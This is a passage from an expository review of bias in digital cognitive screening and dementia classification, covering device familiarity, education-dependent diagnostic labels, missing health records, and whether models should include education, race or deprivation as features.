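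The clearest evidence that the device matters comes from a study in which Andias and colleagues gave the same people Brain on Track, a Portuguese cognitive test, on a computer and a tablet in the same session. Participants aged 65 or over averaged 140 points on the computer and 159 on the tablet. Half of the participants started with each device, so practice should not explain the gap. In the older group, 98% used a tablet or smartphone every day, but only 42% used a computer that often. They may have done better on the tablet because they were used to touchscreens, or because the tablet version is easier for everyone. Young adults also scored higher on the tablet, though by only 13 points.

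Two weeks later, the young adults had improved by 20 points on the tablet and the older adults by 8. Katteri and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so practice effects are not always larger in older people. Everyone in the Portuguese study could already use both devices independently, so the older participants may have had less to learn.

### The MMSE on paper and on a tablet

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave the MMSE to 47 people aged 65 or over in Guangzhou, China, on paper and on a tablet, two weeks apart and in random order. Participants scored 0.79 points lower on the tablet. Most of the difference came from the memory items, for which the tablet played recorded instructions, so the recorded voice may have caused more difficulty than the touchscreen.

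The researchers then examined which characteristics predicted the tablet score, controlling for the paper score, age, sex and education. Participants' ratings of the tablet test for usefulness, ease of use and satisfaction did not predict their scores, but completion time did. Each extra minute was associated with a score about 0.62 points lower. Slower participants may have been unfamiliar with tablets, or they may have had impairment that the paper score missed.

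The ratings are weak evidence that digital skill doesn't matter, because they measured people's opinions of the test rather than their skill, and only 41 people completed the questionnaire. Wu, Feng and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people with more touchscreen experience scored higher on an electronic MoCA.

Participants with six years of schooling or less showed signs of difficulty with the test. They rated its ease of learning at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for those with more than 12 years, and took 9.2 minutes to finish it, compared with 5.8. Digital skill and schooling could therefore both affect the score, and an adjustment for one might partly adjust for the other.

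The tablet version produced lower scores but performed better as a screening test in this study. Its AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.65 on paper, and it detected 91% of impaired people instead of 55%, with the same false-positive rate of 25%. Judging by these detection rates, the study included only 11 impaired people, of whom the tablet version detected 10 and the paper version 6. Neurologists examined only people who failed at least one version and about a tenth of the others, which probably made both versions look more sensitive than they are. The tablet version's advantage could be real, since harder memory items may reveal mild impairment that easy ones miss, but confirming it would require a larger trial.

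### How accurate digital tools are

*Digital Tools for Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Bonvino, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 studies with 4,786 participants. Sensitivity was 81% and the false-positive rate was about 20%. About 40% of the participants were impaired. In a screening programme where only 20% were impaired, about half of the people flagged would be healthy.

False positives were more common in studies with older healthy participants. The healthy groups averaged about 71 years old. Taken at face value, the estimated trend implies that the false-positive rate would rise from 20% at that age to about 35% in groups ten years older. Bonvino and colleagues suggest that normal ageing can resemble mild impairment, and that older people with little experience of technology may struggle with the tools. The trend cannot separate these explanations, because it is based on the average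 age of participants in each study.

They had also planned to examine education and familiarity with technology, but too few studies reported them consistently enough to analyze. The 81% and 20% are therefore averages over people whose digital skill is mostly unknown, and could hide large differences between confident and hesitant users.

### People who never enter the data

Many studies of digital tests exclude people who cannot use the device. Andias and colleagues required participants to use a computer and a tablet without help. Dhanam and colleagues expected people to have their own smartphone, and recruited them from an online registry whose members tend to have more experience with technology than the general public. They told 33,470 eligible people about the study, and 1,829 (about 5%) enrolled. Participants completed 82% of the tasks, but this is little evidence of how those who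 did not enroll would have managed.

Device users are also healthier. In an American study by Levy and colleagues, described in the supplement, 7.8% of older internet users were cognitively impaired, compared with 20.4% of the general older population. A test that works only for internet users could therefore miss many of the people who most need it.

The effect can be large. In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 older people can use a testing app. If 10% of them and 30% of the other 300 are impaired, 160 people are impaired, but only 70 of those can take the test. With a sensitivity of 81%, the app detects 57 of them. A study of app users would correctly report a sensitivity of 81%, but the screening programme would find only 36% of the impaired people in the population.

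Exclusion can also make digital skill look less important than it is. The people with the least skill are missing from the training data, and those with little experience who enrol anyway are probably sharper than most people with the same experience. Both effects weaken the link between low skill and impairment in the data. A developer might then conclude that the model does not need to account for skill, and release the model to people whose scores depend heavily on skill.

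Recording who declined, who needed help and who gave up would at least show how common these problems are. Failure to complete a digital test should not automatically count as a sign of impairment, because a healthy person who has never used a tablet may also fail. A paper test or an interview would give that person a usable result.

### Practice sessions, questionnaires and change over time

A practice session lets people learn the controls before their scores count. Brain on Track already includes one in clinical use, and Andias and colleagues recommend practice for people of all ages. But one session may not be enough. In Katteri and colleagues' study, the gap between older and younger people narrowed steadily over the week, but by only about 0.01 standard deviations per session.

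Practice results may also be worth keeping. Katteri and colleagues report that in their earlier research with paper tests, people improved less with practice around the onset of dementia. A lack of improvement may therefore be an early symptom, which a developer would miss by discarding the practice sessions.

Questionnaires about familiarity with digital devices are easy to give, but simple ones may not distinguish between people. When Andias and colleagues asked their 50 older participants how often they used a tablet or smartphone, 49 said they used one every day. This does not show whether someone can only take calls or can also install an app and follow on-screen instructions. Questions about current use also cannot separate people who never learned from those who recently stopped. It would be more useful to ask what people used to do with their devices and whether they have given anything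 up. A relative could help answer if the person's memory is poor.

Comparing people with their own earlier scores removes the effect of digital skill only if that skill stays the same. A person who is getting used to the app may improve enough to hide a decline, while a new phone or a redesigned screen may cause a drop in scores that looks like illness. Using the same device and an established baseline would reduce both problems.

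Single scores also vary too much to show small changes. Andias and colleagues calculated that an older person's Brain on Track score must change by 53 points, a third of the group's average, to exceed normal measurement error. Averaging scores over many sessions is more precise, but older people may need more sessions. On the price-memory test in Katteri and colleagues' study, the average reached a reliability of 0.90 after 10 sessions in the younger group and 27 in the older group.

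## Diagnoses and records that depend on education or income

Researchers measure the accuracy of paper and digital tests against diagnoses. When schooling or income affects those diagnoses, researchers call the problem label bias. It is hard to notice because a classifier that learns the bias agrees well with the biased diagnoses.

### When the label counts low schooling as illness

Suppose that 10% of people with less schooling and 10% of people with more schooling are ill. Clinicians base the diagnosis on a test with a single raw cutoff for both groups, and its error rates are the same as in the earlier two-group example. Its sensitivity is 84% in people with less schooling and 50% in people with more, and its false-positive rates are 16% and 2%. The table shows the labels for 1,000 people in each group.

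| Group | Ill, labelled impaired | Healthy, labelled impaired | All labelled impaired |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Less schooling | 84 of 100 | 144 of 900 | 228 (23%) |
| More schooling | 50 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 68 (7%) |

People with less schooling are more than three times as likely to be labeled impaired, although the true rates are equal. A classifier with access to years of schooling will therefore learn to treat low schooling as a sign of disease. Schooling alone predicts the labels with an AUC of 0.66, but it predicts true illness no better than chance (AUC 0.5).

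A model that reproduced these labels exactly would have 100% measured accuracy and appear to satisfy equalized odds, with no misses or false positives in either group. It would actually miss half of the ill people with more schooling and wrongly flag 16% of the healthy people with less schooling.

A model that detected the illness perfectly would look worse on these labels, so a developer who used them to compare the two models would choose the wrong one. The perfect model would agree with the label for 89% of people, only slightly more than a rule that classifies everyone as healthy (85%). Its measured sensitivity would be 37% in people with less schooling and 74% in people with more, so it would look unfair as well as inaccurate.

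No other accuracy figure computed on the same labels would reveal the mistake. A second population could have identical data but with every label correct, so that 23% of one group and 7% of the other really are ill. Accuracy, AUC, calibration and sensitivity by group depend only on those data and the model's predictions, so they would be the same for both populations. A larger sample would not help, and neither would a separate test set labelled by the same procedure. Telling the two populations apart requires information from outside the dataset.

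### When the label removes part of education's effect

The opposite error can occur when the diagnosis uses corrected scores. Under the usual criteria for mild cognitive impairment, a person must perform worse than expected for their age and education. Some dementia labels also adjust for age and education. *The 10/66 Dementia Research Group's fully operationalised DSM-IV dementia computerized diagnostic algorithm* describes one that can count memory as impaired if a score is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average for the person's age and education group. Other labels apply the same test cutoffs to everyone, such as the one from a national American survey that Chyr, Wolff and colleagues (2024) use in *Analysis of agreement between measures of subjective cognitive impairment and probable dementia*.

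Suppose now that illness really is twice as common in people with less schooling, at 20% compared with 10%. Illness lowers scores by two standard deviations, and a corrected label applies to anyone who scores more than one standard deviation below their group's average. The next table shows the share of each group that would get the label.

| Basis of the label | Less schooling | More schooling | Ratio |
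|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True illness | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Raw cutoff | 30% | 7% | 4.4 |
| Norms from healthy people | 30% | 23% | 1.3 |
| Norms from everyone in the group | 16% | 15% | 1.1 |

The raw cutoff more than doubles the true ratio of illness between the low-schooling and high-schooling groups. Norms from healthy people shrink the ratio because they add many false positives to both groups. Norms from everyone nearly remove the difference between the groups, because ill people lower their group's average score and widen its spread, so the cutoff falls furthest in the group with the most illness. Schooling would be almost useless as a predictor in a classifier trained on labels from these norms, even though low schooling doubles the risk.

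A developer who trains one model on raw labels in one country and a second model on corrected labels in another might conclude that schooling matters more in the first country. Corrected labels can also make corrected test scores look more accurate than they are.

A uniform threshold can create a different false link when researchers study only people who have a diagnosis. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, a review of research on schooling and ability, points out that more educated people start from a higher level, so they are likely to cross the threshold by a given age only if they decline unusually fast. Among diagnosed people, more education then appears to go with faster decline, even if the two are unrelated in the population. A model trained on diagnosed patients to predict the speed of decline could learn this false link.

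### Dementia classifications in the Health and Retirement Study

The Health and Retirement Study (HRS) interviews about 19,000 Americans over 50 every two years but does not diagnose dementia. Researchers classify participants with algorithms that use memory tests, difficulties with everyday tasks and, for people who cannot answer, the replies of a relative or carer. Many of these algorithms rely on a smaller study, in which nurses and technicians assessed 856 participants in person and experts then diagnosed them.

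*Comparison of methods for algorithmic classification of dementia status* (2019) checked five algorithms against those diagnoses. The table gives the results for 760 people in the data commonly used to develop the algorithms. In each pair, the first figure is for people who did not finish high school and the second for people who did.

| Algorithm | Uses education | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
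|---|---|---:|---:|
| Herzog–Wallace | No | 50%, 57% | 7%, 0% |
| Langa–Weir | No | 79%, 71% | 30%, 5% |
| Crimmins | In part | 90%, 90% | 32%, 11% |
| Hurd | Yes | 75%, 79% | 13%, 4% |
| Wu | No | 81%, 74% | 22%, 4% |

All five algorithms had more false positives among people with less schooling. The Langa–Weir algorithm classifies anyone who scores 6 or less out of 27 as having dementia, regardless of schooling, and its pattern was close to the invented example. Its false-positive rate also differed by race, at 39% for Black participants and 9% for White participants. The sample deliberately included many impaired people, so false positives are rarer in the general population. After weighting, Langa–Weir's overall false-positive rate fell from 17% to 3%, but substantial differences between groups remained.

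Using education in the algorithm did not reliably eliminate the gap in false-positive rates. The gap was 9 percentage points for the Hurd algorithm, which uses education for everyone, and 21 points for the Crimmins algorithm, which uses it for people who answer for themselves.

The choice of algorithm for classifying dementia affects what researchers conclude about its causes. In *Classification Matters*, Nam, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied four algorithms to HRS participants who were 70 or older in 2010 and followed them until 2020. With the Langa–Weir algorithm, people who had finished high school developed dementia at a 61% lower rate than people who had not (hazard ratio 0.39). With the Hudomiet algorithm, the rate was only 34% lower (0.66). Estimates of the rate for Black participants ranged from 1.81 to 2.69 times the rate for White participants.

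The HRS has no repeated clinical diagnoses to show which estimate is best, but the pattern fits label bias. Langa–Weir had the widest gaps in false-positive rates by both education and race in the 2019 comparison, and it gave the largest differences in Nam and colleagues' analysis. An algorithm called Expert gave the lowest racial ratio. Its developers chose separate cutoffs for racial and ethnic groups to make its error rates similar across them. *Development of Algorithmic Dementia Ascertainment for Racial/Ethnic Disparities Research* (2020) describes earlier algorithms as "ill-suited" to comparing those groups.

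When formal diagnoses are unavailable, *Implications of the Use of Algorithmic Diagnoses or Medicare Claims* (2020) recommends using several algorithms. Comparing their results can show that a finding depends on the choice of label, but the algorithms may share a bias, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that the finding is right. *Assessing the 10/66 dementia classification algorithm for international comparative analyses* (2025) compared five algorithms with clinical diagnoses and found that all five overestimated the link between low education and dementia. The sample was too small to show precisely how much they differed.

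### Diagnosis codes and doctors' reports

Developers often take labels from insurance records instead, where a patient counts as having dementia if a doctor has entered a code for it. Gianattasio, Steffan and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition*, linked the HRS to records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Among 7,901 participants, the codes identified 50% of those the Expert algorithm classified as having dementia, with a false-positive rate of 3%. These figures measure agreement between two imperfect labels, since the reference was not a clinical diagnosis.

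People with more than a high school education had fewer errors of both kinds. Gianattasio and colleagues suggest that educated people are better at recognising and describing their symptoms, while cognitive reserve protects those without dementia from a wrong diagnosis. The HRS classification may also be less accurate for people with less schooling, which could also explain the difference. The classification would then disagree with the codes more often in that group, even if doctors were equally accurate in both groups.

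People who also had Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, were less likely to have dementia without a diagnosis code, but more likely to have a code without dementia. They may see doctors more often because they are in poorer health. The codes identified 60% of dementia cases in one south-eastern region and 36% on the Pacific coast. A model trained on the codes could therefore predict different risks for regions that differ only in how doctors diagnose dementia.

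Whether someone counts as a case can also depend on access to care. A standard Medicare definition used to require one outpatient claim for dementia within three years and now requires two within two years. *Changes in Medicare's Chronic Condition Files and Disparities in Dementia Identification* (2025) warns that the change may disproportionately affect people with limited access to care, who have fewer chances to receive a second code. In Wang, Pate and colleagues (2025), *Developing A Novel Algorithm to Identify Incident and Prevalent Dementia*, the estimated risk of dementia in one Medicare sample ranged from 3.0% to 12.5%, depending on the algorithm used to identify cases.

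Self-reported diagnoses have similar limits. Klee, Langa and Leist (2024), in *Performance of probable dementia classification in a European multi-country survey*, found 61% fewer reported cases than national estimates implied. Some of this shortfall may arise because people with dementia are less likely to complete a survey. The reported diagnoses were still the training label for several machine learning models, whose features included education. Such a model can learn to predict both who is ill and who receives and reports a diagnosis.

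Using separate Langa–Weir cutoffs for each country reduced the shortfall to 30%. But some of these cutoffs came from the same national estimates, so a closer case count does not prove that they identified the right people.

### Missing records

People who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded symptoms and fewer diagnoses. A classifier can therefore learn to predict a healthy label from an empty record, and its predictions will match the labels in the test data.

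Suppose 100 poorer people and 100 richer people have dementia, and doctors have diagnosed 50 of the poorer people and 90 of the richer ones. A classifier flags 80% of the diagnosed people in each group and nobody without a diagnosis. Its sensitivity measured against diagnoses is 80% in both groups, but it flags only 40 of the 100 poorer people with dementia, compared with 72 of the 100 richer ones.

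Razzano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, cites a 2022 study by Juhn and colleagues as evidence that missing data cause this kind of bias. They tested two models that predicted asthma attacks in children at a clinic in Minnesota, and measured each family's wealth by the size and value of its home. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate, which would be 50% for guessing, was 53% for the poorest quarter of the children and 39% for the rest with one model, and 54% and 43% with the other.

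In the training data, 41% of the poorer children had no recorded asthma severity, compared with 24% of the others. These children had records that lacked this one entry, although Razzano describes the records themselves as missing. Poorer children who met the criteria for asthma were also slightly more likely to be undiagnosed (12% compared with 9.8%).

The evidence that incomplete records caused the extra errors is weak. Only 15 children in the test data were in the poorest group, and 8 of them had an attack. The first model predicted 3 of those 8 attacks, so one more correct prediction would have raised its sensitivity from 38% to 50%. Juhn and colleagues also did not test whether completing the records would have narrowed the gap.

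In a larger study from the same county, *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of model to predict dementia a year ahead from five years of records. Diagnoses came from a committee of experts for one group of 3,041 people and from diagnosis codes for another group of 19,572. In both groups, most models made more errors for poorer people. These differences were significant in formal tests, but the confidence intervals for richer and poorer people overlap in every comparison that combines men and women.

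The gap with committee diagnoses suggests that biased codes are not the whole explanation, and missing records do not fully explain it either. Poorer people had more years without a visit on most measures of poverty. But when Liu, Garg and colleagues ranked neighbourhoods within the state, poorer people in the committee-diagnosed group had fewer such years (an average of 0.11, compared with 0.14 for the others), and one model's average error rate was still higher for them (36%, compared with 28%).

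Classifiers sometimes perform better for poorer patients. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* reports that classifiers for childhood obesity performed slightly better for children with Medicaid than for the whole population. Identifying obesity requires only a height and a weight, so the label may depend less on repeated visits than a diagnosis of asthma or dementia does.

### Health costs as a label for health need

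An accurately recorded label can still measure the wrong thing. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. It predicted each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from about 18% to 47%.

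The costs were correct, so checking the predictions against later bills would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with separate measures of illness. A dementia classifier that used spending on memory care as its label could make the same mistake with income.

### Better labels and their limits

Diagnosis by a panel of experts is the most direct remedy. A panel can consider test results, medical records, a neurological examination and an interview with a relative, so a low score does not automatically lead to a diagnosis. But panel members see the test scores and know the person's schooling, and they may adjust too much or too little for that schooling. Panels are also expensive, which keeps samples small.

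In *Using Transfer Learning to Improve Algorithmic Dementia Classification*, Leist, Glymour and colleagues (2024) combine the two kinds of label to reduce the cost. They first train a model on 6,630 HRS participants with imprecise labels, then refine it on a smaller group with clinical assessments. They report better accuracy within racial and ethnic groups. The second stage can correct a bias from the first only if the smaller group includes enough people with little schooling to reveal it.

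Biological markers would avoid the effect of schooling on test scores, but the classifier would then detect Alzheimer's disease rather than impairment. *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification* notes that examining the brain gives a definitive answer about Alzheimer's disease, but only after death. Families who agree to an autopsy may also differ from others in education and income.

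Reports from relatives are a cheaper alternative. The 10/66 Dementia Research Group, which studies low- and middle-income countries, based its diagnosis partly on them. It did so because education and literacy biased the existing tests from rich countries, according to *A review of the 10/66 dementia research group*. The group's algorithm combines memory and other cognitive tests with a psychiatric interview and a relative's account of decline. In Cuba, the algorithm agreed with clinicians more often than the label with education norms did, but the two labels also differed in other ways. *Development and validation of a dementia risk prediction model* uses the 10/66 diagnosis as its training label.

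This approach reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In pilot tests, a short version of the assessment detected 94% of dementia cases, with false-positive rates of 7.3% in people with little education and 3.4% in people with more. If 10% of each group had dementia, it would label 16% and 12% as having it, which is closer to the true 10% than the 23% and 7% in the first example.

Simpler questions about cognition are less reliable. Chyr and colleagues examined a survey question, answered by participants or their representatives, about difficulty remembering, concentrating or making decisions. Judged against the survey's dementia label, the question produced more false positives among people with less education. The label uses the same test cutoffs for everyone, so its own errors may also depend on schooling.

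### Bias analysis with assumed error rates

Researchers who cannot improve the labels can estimate how much the errors matter. If they know the label's error rates in a group, they can calculate the true share of ill people:

true share = (labelled share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the first example, this removes the false difference and gives 10% for both groups: (0.228 − 0.16) / (0.84 − 0.16) for people with less schooling, and (0.068 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02) for people with more.

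The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. If the researchers assume a false-positive rate of 12% instead of 16% for people with less schooling, their estimate rises from 10% to 15%. If they assume a sensitivity of 67% and a false-positive rate of 5% for everyone, they get 29% and 3%, which are further from the truth than the uncorrected labels.

A more cautious analysis tries a range of error rates. *Physical activity, cognitive decline, and risk of dementia*, a study of British civil servants, varied the assumed sensitivity of its dementia records from 50% to 80% and the false-positive rate from 0% to 3%, and allowed the errors to depend on how active people were. Under these plausible ranges, if 5% of a group had a recorded diagnosis, the true share could be anywhere from 2.6% to 10%.

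It is better to measure the error rates. *Misclassification in Dementia Data in the Cardiovascular Health Study* (Odden, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) compared routine records with expert diagnoses in part of its sample to assess errors in the whole sample. To correct a bias related to schooling, researchers would need to make this comparison separately at each level of education.

Bias analysis corrects estimates for groups but does not show which individuals are mislabeled. It can also adjust a classifier's measured accuracy, but the standard calculation assumes that, among people with the same true health status, the classifier's errors are unrelated to errors in the labels. A classifier trained on those labels often violates this assumption because it has learned to repeat their errors.

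## Including, dropping or swapping socio-demographic features

Even with a sound label, developers have to decide whether to include education, age or digital skill in a classifier, leave them out, or replace them with other features. Most of the research on this choice is about race, and some is about neighbourhood poverty. Much of the reasoning applies to education too, but the figures do not.

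### Dropping a feature

A developer who worries that a feature is unfair may remove it. Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, call the idea behind this fairness through unawareness, which counts an algorithm as fair as long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes such as race or gender. The idea is appealing because a model that never receives a person's schooling cannot directly use it against them.

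Other features still carry some of the information in a dropped feature. Danesi and colleagues point out that postcode, job and spending habits can stand in for race in credit scoring. Insurance status and the pattern of a person's illnesses can do the same in health records, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose that 30% of 1,000 people with less schooling are ill, compared with 10% of 1,000 people with more. In the first group, 80% have manual jobs, compared with 20% in the second. Among people with the same schooling, the job makes no difference to risk. The 1,000 manual workers then include 260 ill people (240 with less schooling and 20 with more), and the 1,000 others include 140. A model that uses only the job will therefore predict a risk of 26% for manual workers and 14% for everyone else.

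| Feature in the model | Average predicted risk, less schooling | Average predicted risk, more schooling |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Job | 23.6% | 16.4% |
| Education | 30% | 10% |

Without schooling or job as a feature, the model underestimates the risk of people with less schooling by a third. Adding the job restores about a third of the true difference between the groups, but some people's estimates are far off. The model gives the 200 people with less schooling who had office jobs a risk of 14% instead of 30%, and the 200 manual workers with more schooling 26% instead of 10%.

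Dropping education can also cause the opposite error. If schooling mainly affects test performance, a model without education as an input will treat some low scores as signs of illness and overestimate the risk of people with less schooling.

Heart-risk scores provide the closest real case to dropping education. Kimenai, Pirondini and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic Deprivation*, tested three scores on 15,506 people in Scotland. Each estimates the risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event over ten years. The Scottish score, ASSIGN, includes the deprivation of the person's neighbourhood, while the European SCORE2 and the American Pooled Cohort Equations leave it out. They first adjusted each score to match the average risk in the whole sample.

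| Score | Uses deprivation | Most deprived: predicted, observed | Least deprived: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ASSIGN | Yes | 8.39%, 9.13% | 6.45%, 6.21% |
| SCORE2 | No | 4.63%, 6.43% | 4.72%, 3.97% |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | No | 4.66%, 6.69% | 4.85%, 4.22% |

The observed risks vary by row because each score counts a different set of events. SCORE2 predicted almost the same risk for both groups, although the most deprived people had about 60% more events. They were also much more likely to smoke (30% compared with 9%), so including smoking in the score did not make up for leaving out deprivation, even though the two are closely linked.

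ASSIGN differs from the other scores in more than its use of deprivation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deprivation. But when Kimenai and colleagues refitted all three models to include it, deprivation contributed significantly to prediction in men.

A model can sometimes do without a socio-demographic feature. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) developed models of lung cancer risk using data from 480,488 people in UK Biobank, a British health study. Including neighbourhood deprivation made no meaningful difference, probably because the other features already contained most of the relevant information.

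The effect of dropping a feature also depends on how the features cause one another. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, estimated causal graphs from six datasets. They looked for pairs of graphs that fit the data about equally well but differed in the direction or strength of some arrows. They then generated new data from each graph, trained classifiers on it, and measured the gap in sensitivity between groups such as men and women.

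In income-prediction data based on an American census, removing gender narrowed the gap by 13 percentage points under one graph and widened it by 9 under another. Selecting among the other features had equally unpredictable effects. One method keeps only the highest-ranked features, much as the developers of the Vigo chatbot did. In the heart disease data, it widened the gap by 10 points under one graph and narrowed it by 14 under another.

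The sizes of these effects are uncertain because some figures differ between the paper's text and tables. Five of the six datasets are not clinical (they cover subjects such as income, reoffending and exam results), and the heart disease dataset has only 297 records. But the same problem arises with digital skill, which could affect impairment or be affected by it. A developer who doesn't know the direction of causation cannot assume that removing the feature will make a classifier fairer.

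### The argument for including every useful feature

The opposite policy is to include any feature that improves prediction. The economist Charles Manski defends this policy for race in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2021). A clinician who knows the risk for each combination of the features already in use and an additional one can still ignore the additional feature and decide as before, so the best decisions with it cannot be worse, on average, than the best decisions without it. They are better if knowing the additional feature changes the right decision for some patients.

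In the example above, a model without features gives everyone a risk of 20%. If a referral is worthwhile above a risk of 15%, this model refers everybody, while a model with education does not refer the 1,000 people whose risk is 10%. If a referral is worthwhile above 5%, both models refer everybody, so including education does not change who is referred.

The argument holds even if z doesn't cause the illness. Manski compares race with a family history of breast cancer, which predicts the disease because relatives share genes and live in similar environments. Doctors use family history without knowing how much each contributes. Manski concludes that removing race from risk assessments would harm patients of all races, and the same reasoning applies to education wherever it helps to predict illness.

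However, it assumes that clinicians know the true risks, act in each patient's interest, and can treat one patient without affecting the care of another. Biased labels violate the first assumption, and a long waiting list at a memory clinic violates the last.

### Large statistical gains and small clinical ones

In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) measured the practical value of adding race and ethnicity to a model that predicts diabetes from age and body mass index. They used data on about 18,000 American adults. Without race and ethnicity, the model was badly calibrated for some groups. For example, about 2% of Asian Americans with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes. Adding income, insurance, family history and several other features did not correct this, but adding race and ethnicity largely did.

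The clinical benefit was much smaller. When screening was recommended above a risk of about 1.5%, the two models led to the same recommendation for 84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black people. If screening costs $100, including race was worth about $1.50 per person overall and nearly $8 per Asian American.

The gain is small because most people whose recommendation changes have a risk close to the threshold, where screening does them little good or harm. Coots and colleagues value finding a case at 70 times the cost of screening, so screening someone with risk p has a net value of 70p − 1, in units of that cost. This is zero at a risk of 1.4%. A person with a risk of 2% who is not screened loses only 0.4 units, or $40.

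Coots and colleagues estimate that including race would be worth about ten times as much to racial minorities if the budget covered only the riskiest half of Americans. The threshold would then rise to about 6%, and a person at that threshold who missed out would lose $320.

The principle should carry over to education, but the size of the effect could be very different. Including education may change few important decisions if a cognitive screening test leads only to a second test that anyone can have, but the choice to include it matters more if the screening test determines who gets one of a few specialist appointments. The diabetes survey also included laboratory tests, so its labels probably depended less on access to a doctor than dementia diagnoses do.

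### Objections to inclusion

A poorly measured feature is less useful than the argument for including it suggests. Hospitals often record race crudely. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) had to sort 33 different entries for race into five groups using the first word of each. Years of schooling are easier to record but are also a crude measure.

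Stigma is harder to quantify. Coots and colleagues warn that using race can encourage the belief that racial differences in health are biological and reduce trust in medicine. Manski accepts that the fear of misuse is understandable, but knows of no research on how many patients object. People might also resent a computer treating them as more likely to have dementia because they left school early.

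The history of race corrections supports some of this fear. Horsfall and colleagues describe a formula that raised estimates of kidney function in Black patients by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle. The higher estimates delayed diagnoses and made it harder for these patients to qualify for a transplant. The extra MoCA point for people with less schooling similarly treats part of a group's worse result as harmless.

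Removing a correction can do harm as well. Horsfall and colleagues report an estimate that race-neutral lung function equations would double disability payments to Black adults, because more of them would count as impaired. But a lower lung function result can also keep someone from getting an operation they need. When researchers gave surgeons hypothetical cases, switching to race-neutral equations reduced referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%.

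The most serious objection to including a socio-demographic feature is that it can lead a model to repeat unequal care. Licoppe and colleagues studied this with data from 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department. They trained two neural networks to predict which patients the hospital would admit. Both networks used the same information, including age, vital signs and the patient's main complaint, but only one also used race. Both were 76.75% accurate, with AUCs of 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it.

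| Patients | Sensitivity: without race, with race | False-positive rate: without race, with race |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 61.3%, 59.2% | 14.1%, 12.9% |
| White | 64.7%, 65.4% | 17.1%, 17.9% |
| Black | 53.5%, 43.2% | 11.5%, 7.1% |
| Hispanic | 48.9%, 38.9% | 10.1%, 5.8% |

Among Black patients, the model that included race correctly flagged about 735 fewer admissions than the other model, but it also flagged about 774 fewer visits that did not lead to admission. These changes nearly cancel out, so comparing accuracy alone would miss both.

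The label was the hospital's past admission decision, which may differ from the patient's need. About 43% of White patients' visits led to admission, compared with 29% of Black patients' and 25% of Hispanic patients'. The lower predictions for Black and Hispanic patients may be right if their problems were less serious on average. But if doctors admitted them less often than equally ill White patients, the model with race learned to reproduce that disparity. The study cannot distinguish these explanations. The model without race still had lower sensitivity for Black and Hispanic patients, missing a larger share of their admissions.

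With education and dementia, the shift could go the other way. Recorded dementia is more common among people with less schooling, so including education may raise both sensitivity and the false-positive rate in that group. As with race, whether this is an improvement depends on whether the labels are right.

### Swapping education for digital skill

Two models that use different features can also have the same accuracy but make different errors. Suppose healthy people with more schooling and high digital skill score an average of 28 on a tablet memory test. Less schooling and low digital skill each lower the score by 2 points, illness lowers it by 4, and the standard deviation is 2. The four combinations of schooling and skill are equally common, and illness is equally common in each.

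One model adjusts its cutoff for education, and the other for digital skill. Each sets the cutoff 2 points below the average for healthy people with the same level of education or digital skill. In both models, the cutoff is therefore 23 for the lower level and 25 for the higher level.

| Schooling and digital skill | Education model: ill missed, healthy flagged | Skill model: ill missed, healthy flagged |
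|---|---:|---:|
| Less schooling, low skill | 7%, 31% | 7%, 31% |
| Less schooling, high skill | 31%, 7% | 7%, 31% |
| More schooling, low skill | 7%, 31% | 31%, 7% |
| More schooling, high skill | 31%, 7% | 31%, 7% |

The model that uses education and the model that uses digital skill both detect 81% of ill people and flag 19% of healthy ones, so the usual summary figures are the same for both. But switching from education to digital skill makes the test much more likely to detect illness in someone with little schooling who is good with computers, and less likely to detect it in a graduate who has never used a tablet.

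A fairness check could miss the difference too. The education model has equal error rates at both levels of schooling but very unequal ones at the two levels of digital skill. The skill model has the reverse problem. Developers who check only the feature they adjusted for will conclude that either model is fair.

A model with both features could set the cutoff 2 points below the healthy average in each of the four groups. It would miss 16% of ill people and flag 16% of healthy ones in every group.

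### Swapping race for area deprivation

The best-documented swap of this kind is in American heart-risk scores. The Pooled Cohort Equations use race. Their proposed replacement, the American Heart Association's 2023 PREVENT equations, leaves race out and offers neighbourhood deprivation as an optional feature. In Britain, by contrast, the QRISK score included area deprivation from 2007, and QRISK2 added ethnicity a year later, as Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025) note in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*. The current version, QRISK3, uses both.

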